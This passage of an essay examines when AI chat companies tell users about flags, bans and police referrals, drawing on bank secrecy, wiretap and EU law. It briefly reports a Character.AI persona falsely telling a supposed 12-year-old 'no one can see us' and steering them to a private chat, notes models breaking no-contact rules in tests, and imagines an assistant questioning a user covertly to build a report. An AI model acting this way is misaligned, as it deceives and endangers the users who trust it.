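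Whether a referral betrays the user depends partly on what the user expected. Someone who knows that staff may report threats and types one anyway has little ground to complain that the company deceived them. But a clause that users never read doesn't change what they expect, even if it gives the company a defense in court. A company could check what users expect by asking a sample of them, a month after they sign up, who may read a flagged chat and what may happen next. If most answer incorrectly, the notice has failed, even if its wording is clear.

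Terms that users don't read are still useful because journalists and lawyers read them and can hold the company to them. They offer limited protection if the company is sold. Brinsa reports in *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid* that a bidder has offered $10 million for a package that includes the companion app Character.AI and its users' chat histories. The deal depends on transferring those histories without asking the users again.

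### As the conversation gets close to a line

Psychologists discuss the limits of confidentiality with patients rather than relying on a signed form. The American Psychological Association's ethics code requires this discussion at the start, unless that isn't feasible, and again when new circumstances call for it. An assistant could do the same. When the fired man first writes about his manager, it could mention that staff may read conversations about violence and may call the police if they think somebody is in danger.

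He could then explain, for example, that he is writing a crime novel, and the reviewer would have his explanation in the record instead of having to guess. A man with a real plan could make the same claim, but the reviewer can judge how convincing it is and compare it with the man's earlier chats. The reminder might also make the user stop and think about what he is saying.

The notice might equally make the user close the chat window. More than half of the abuse survivors who had heard a similar warning said it changed what they shared. Someone planning harm could also try several wordings to learn which ones trigger the notice.

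Whether telling does more good than harm depends on how likely the user is to be dangerous. Let *q* be that chance, *E* the benefit to a harmless user of knowing in time to explain, and *D* the extra harm that a dangerous user would do because of the notice. Telling is better if

(1 − *q*)*E* > *qD*.

About one in 1,100 unreviewed flags from the invented classifier in the discussion of errors is right, so telling the user is better unless *D* is more than about 1,100 times *E*. After review, about one flag in seven is right, and telling is worse once *D* exceeds about six times *E*. If the man has named the side door and the hour, and staff think he is as likely as not to mean it, telling him is worse if *D* exceeds *E* at all. It surely does, because *D* involves a life and *E* a chance to explain. The best time to warn users is therefore early, when the company knows least and most of the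 people it warns are harmless.

An early warning should not read like an accusation, because about a million harmless people would see it in the same example. A suitable wording would be "Staff may read conversations about violence," which is true for every user.

OpenAI already gives such a notice for one feature, Trusted Contact. Before OpenAI contacts anyone, ChatGPT tells the user that it may do so. This is a much easier case, because the user chose the contact, and a suicidal person who knows that a friend may call is not a danger to the friend. But the feature shows that OpenAI can put a specific notice into a chat when it becomes relevant.

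### When the company acts

A company can't hide a ban from the person it bans, so the argument is about whether to explain it. OpenAI describes most bans for violence as a matter between the company and the user, "making clear they have crossed a line." But if the company tells the fired man only that he broke the rules, he won't know whether the problem was his sentence about the manager, his ten evenings of anger or a question about alarm systems, so he can't appeal properly or avoid repeating it.

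A company can tell a user a lot about why it acted against him without revealing how its detection works. It could name the rule, give the date of the conversation, quote the message and state whether a person read it. The usual objection is that explanations help people evade detection. The user already knows what he wrote, but he would learn which message led to the action, and a spammer testing a thousand accounts could use that to avoid getting caught. A company can reasonably tell spammers less than it tells someone who has had one account for three years.

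A referral is different, because telling the user beforehand could get somebody killed. He might go after his manager at once, hide the gun, or be waiting for the officers. Even people who care a lot about privacy would probably accept not telling him for those hours.

A ban can alert a user that he has been referred to the police. If OpenAI locks the man out of ChatGPT on the night he described his plan, he may guess that somebody has read it. Closing the account immediately, which OpenAI aims to do after a serious offense, could therefore warn a dangerous person several hours before the police reach him. The company could ask the police whether to wait, but if it waits, the account stays open and he can keep talking to an assistant that may have no information about the referral.

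Notices can also fail to arrive. Brinsa mentions a test of ChatGPT in which two of four linked parent accounts received no warning during deliberately high-risk conversations. Four accounts are too few to estimate a failure rate, but parents can't be sure a child is safe just because they haven't received a warning.

### After the danger has passed

None of the six companies says that it tells users after reporting them on its own initiative. Five promise, with exceptions, to tell users when a government asks for their data. If an emergency delays that notice, Google and Meta promise to send it once the emergency has passed. So a man whose chats Google gives to the police on its own initiative may never find out, though he probably would eventually if the police had asked for them.

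This is hard to justify. Nobody outside the company checks the grounds for a referral before the company makes it, so the user's chance to object matters more than it does after a police demand.

A letter telling people that they were reported would matter mainly to those the police looked into and left alone, since people who are arrested already know that something happened. Those left alone may still have a police file, as the people the Irish police cleared did, and they can't ask anyone to correct a report they don't know about.

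Telling the man could be risky here too. The company may not know whether the danger is over, because the police don't have to tell it. The man may be under surveillance. He may have calmed down, and a letter from OpenAI about a very bad night could make him angry again, perhaps at his ex-wife or his manager if he suspects one of them complained.

Cheon and colleagues recommend notifying the user once the risk has ended, unless doing so would obstruct an investigation, increase the risk or breach a legal duty of confidentiality. In those cases the company could delay or omit the notice, but would have to record its reasons. They require advance notice but only recommend this later notice, because none of the laws they used for comparison requires it. US health privacy law comes closest. A patient can ask a hospital for a list of certain disclosures of their information, including those made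 to prevent a serious threat. The hospital doesn't have to volunteer the list, so a patient who suspects nothing will probably never ask for it.

US wiretap law has a better model. After a wiretap ends, the people named in the order must normally receive notice within 90 days, though a judge can postpone it for good cause. An AI company could similarly tell the user 90 days after a referral, unless the police gave written reasons for waiting. Someone outside the company should review long delays, because otherwise they could easily become permanent. OpenAI makes a little over 200 referrals a quarter, so sending these notices should take little work.

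### Why banks may not tell their customers

A US bank that files a suspicious activity report may not tell anyone involved in the transaction that it has done so. An employee who deliberately tips off a customer can face up to five years in prison. The ban has no end date, so a customer may still not know about the report decades later, even if investigators never looked into them.

In *Cotton v. PrivateBancorp* (2002), a federal court in Illinois set out the usual reasons for keeping banks' suspicious activity reports confidential. Disclosure could compromise an investigation, help a criminal avoid detection and reveal how banks spot suspicious activity. It could also embarrass innocent people named in the reports, and banks might file fewer reports if they feared that customers would retaliate.

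Some of these reasons apply to chats, and one applies more strongly. A money launderer who learns of a report can move the money within minutes, and both the evidence and the proceeds are lost. The fired man can't destroy the evidence in his messages, because OpenAI can keep a copy even if he deletes the chat, though he could still throw away a notebook or hide a gun. But learning of a report could also lead him to shoot his manager, while it rarely leads a launderer to kill anyone. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for threats than for money laundering during the first hours or days.

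The case for keeping a referral secret weakens much sooner for a threat of violence than for a bank's report of suspicious payments. Investigators may need years to connect a bank report with others, and one customer's payments may only make sense when somebody looks at ten other accounts. But the police can often find out within a week whether a threat to attack someone tomorrow is real. Once they have visited the user, keeping the referral secret no longer protects anything.

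Protecting innocent users is a good reason not to publish the report or show it to an employer, but an odd reason to keep it from the user. The company can protect the user's privacy by writing only to them. Fear of retaliation is a more serious reason for not telling users, given the man who turned up in Anthropic's lobby, but the company can leave out the reviewer's name.

British law is narrower than the American rule because it makes tipping off a crime only if the disclosure is likely to prejudice an investigation. A legislature that wanted to stop AI companies from warning dangerous users could copy that condition and add a date after which companies may tell the user. Copying the American rule instead would also criminalize disclosures unlikely to prejudice an investigation, such as telling a novelist that the police had once read her draft.

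Even banks can explain more than many of them do. The rule protects the report and anything that would reveal its existence, but not the underlying transactions. A bank can ask a customer where a large deposit came from, as long as it doesn't mention a report. Similarly, a reviewer at an AI company could ask a user what a message meant without disclosing a possible referral.

### An honest answer to "Will you report me?"

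Some users will ask the assistant directly. Suppose the fired man types "Will you report me?" after the sentence about his manager. The assistant could lie, mislead him by leaving something out, or answer wrongly because it doesn't know.

Brinsa gives an example of a plainly false assurance. A researcher pretended to be 12 years old in a chat with Kai, a Character.AI character, and Kai's reply was that "no one can see us." Kai also tried to move the supposed child to a private chat, although the conversation was already as private as it would get. A child would have no way to tell that this one line was fiction, though a defender could call it dialogue from a fictional character.

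Whether silence misleads is less clear-cut. An assistant that helps with a tax return doesn't deceive anyone by not mentioning classifiers. But if the man writes that at least nobody else will ever see this, and the assistant replies only that he can tell it anything, it has let him rely on a mistake it could have corrected in one sentence.

An assistant may also not know how a separate classifier scored the conversation, or whether the company has changed its policy since the model's training ended, as OpenAI did more than once in 2026. This excuses the assistant but not the company, which could put its current policy in the model's instructions or let the model look it up.

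The table compares some answers he might get from an assistant whose company scans chats and sometimes calls the police.

| Answer | Is it true? | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| "No, this stays between us." | No | He talks freely, and feels betrayed if the police come. |
| "I can't report you." | Only of the assistant, and only if it has no way to contact anyone | He may think the whole service is confidential. |
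| "I don't know." | Only about this particular chat | He learns nothing, though the assistant could have told him about the policy. |
| "Yes, if you go on like this." | Probably not, since staff report very few users | He stops talking, whether or not he was dangerous. |
| "I won't contact anyone myself, but the company's systems can flag chats, its staff may read them, and they sometimes call the police if they think someone may get hurt. I can't see whether that has happened here." | Yes, if the policy is current | He can decide what to say. He may hold back. |

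The man wants to know whether the police may come to his door because of what he types. In an ordinary chat window, "I can't report you" is literally correct, but it could falsely reassure him, because a report could still come from elsewhere. Claude's constitution rules out creating false impressions with technically true statements like this one. If the assistant can send email, "can't" is simply false. "I won't" is better, and "my developer trained me not to" is better still, since models have occasionally broken such rules in tests.

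The last answer in the table is long for someone who is upset. The assistant could first say briefly that it won't contact anyone but that people at the company might, and then ask what is worrying him. It could also tell him how rare referrals are. That would reassure most people, but it could mislead a man who has just described a gun and a side door, because he is much more likely to be reported than the average user.

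What an assistant should tell a user also depends on the subject. In August 2025, OpenAI stated that it was "currently not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement," and Cheon and colleagues found nothing that withdrew this. ChatGPT could tell this to an adult who is thinking about suicide and fears a police visit, and it might keep them talking. The other five companies' documents don't rule out such a referral, so their assistants can't honestly offer the same reassurance. Assistants also shouldn't describe a crisis line as completely confidential, because crisis lines send emergency services in a small share of cases.

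In *AI Accomplices? How Three Chatbot Developers Approach Violent Content*, Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno compare what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta publish with what their chatbots say. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, published the paper on November 23, 2026. The commentary *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* cites it in a complaint that outsiders can't see who at Anthropic decides to call the police, how quickly, or what happens to conversations that don't lead to a call.

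This kind of comparison is useful because users are more likely to ask the chatbot than to open the terms, but it is easy to get wrong. Aaronson and Moreno (2026) point out in an earlier paper, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, that each interaction with a chatbot is unique. One reassuring answer therefore doesn't establish what a chatbot usually tells people. A tester would have to ask the same question many times, in different moods and wordings, and repeat the test whenever the model or the policy changed. Meta's Llama models can also run on a user's own computer, where Meta can't read the chat, so the same model may need to give opposite answers depending on who is running it.

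A company may be held to what its chatbot tells users, even if its terms say otherwise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia made the airline compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. US regulators can also punish false promises of privacy. In 2023, the online therapy company BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of sharing health data that it had promised to keep private. A company takes a similar legal risk if its assistant tells people that their secrets are safe while its staff pass some of those secrets to the police.

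### When the assistant keeps talking after a flag

Suppose a classifier flags the fired man's chat and a reviewer opens it twenty minutes later. In the meantime, the assistant keeps sympathizing and asking about his daughter. If it doesn't know about the flag, it isn't pretending. He might still feel tricked when he finds out, because he thought only the assistant was listening.

Ending the conversation would be worse for nearly everyone. He may need it most at that moment, and he might guess from a sudden silence that something was going on. Being kind to a man the police may soon visit is not dishonest in itself, just as a nurse can be kind to a patient after calling security.

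An assistant is being dishonest if it uses warmth to collect evidence against a user. Asking whether the gun is in the house could help keep everyone safe, if the assistant then asks the user to give it to a friend. But if it asks sympathetically which door the manager uses because a reviewer wants a stronger case, it is acting as an undercover interviewer, and users could never be sure why it was being nice to them.

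American courts make a similar distinction for jailhouse informants, who befriend a prisoner and report what he tells them. In *United States v. Henry* (1980), the Supreme Court excluded statements that an informant had deliberately drawn out of a man already indicted. In *Kuhlmann v. Wilson* (1986), it allowed statements that an informant had only listened to. These rulings protect only people who already face charges, and only against the government, so they would not help the fired man. But a company could adopt a rule that, after a flag, the assistant may listen to, calm and advise a user but may not question them to gather material for the report.

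The rule would matter most if the police asked the company to leave an account open. US law enforcement agencies already make such requests to banks so that they can watch where the money goes. In a chat, they would be reading what a user confides to an assistant he trusts. If the police also suggested what the assistant should ask, his lawyer could argue that it was working for the government. If he asked again whether anyone would report him, the assistant would have to give the same honest answer as before. If it knew about the referral, it could decline to discuss it but should not deny it.

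### Rights to reasons and appeal

In the United States, a user who loses an account has few rights beyond those in the company's terms. In the EU, Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that suspends or closes an account because of something the user provided to send the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. If the fired man lived in Lyon, he could expect more than a notice that he had violated the company's policies. The statement must include the facts the company relied on, the rule it applied, whether it used automated tools, and how the user can contest the decision.

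The user could expect to be given reasons only if the assistant counts as a hosting service, which is unsettled. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish reports under the Act, so they evidently accept that it covers at least part of what they do. A service that stores a user's chats and files at his request looks like a host, but a company could reply that storage is incidental to writing answers. Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine would not settle the matter, because the duty to give reasons applies to hosts.

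The Act's right to appeal, through free internal complaints and outside dispute settlement, is narrower still. It covers only online platforms, which store what users provide and also spread it to the public. A private chat doesn't do that, although a customized chatbot that a user publishes might. A banned user in the EU may therefore have a legal right to an explanation but no right to an appeal under this Act, and would then have to rely on the appeals that OpenAI and Anthropic offer voluntarily.

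Article 17 doesn't mention referrals. It covers restrictions on a user's content, payments, service or account, and a company that sends his messages to the police but leaves his account open has restricted none of these. So he would get a detailed explanation if he lost access to ChatGPT, but none if the company's referral led to a police investigation.

The EU's data protection law might fill part of this gap. People can ask a company what personal data it holds about them and who has received it, and in 2023 the EU's highest court held that they are generally entitled to the recipients' actual identities. But the law doesn't count authorities as recipients when they obtain data in a particular inquiry. It is unclear whether this exception covers a referral, since the inquiry may begin only after the authorities receive the data. Member states can also limit access to protect investigations.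 And a user would have to suspect a referral before he thought to ask about it.

An appeal could still help someone who learned of a referral afterward. If OpenAI's reviewers reread the fired man's messages and found that they had misread a scene from his novel, they could send the police a correction and the missing pages. An officer could attach these to the file, so that the next officer to look up his name would see them along with the first report.
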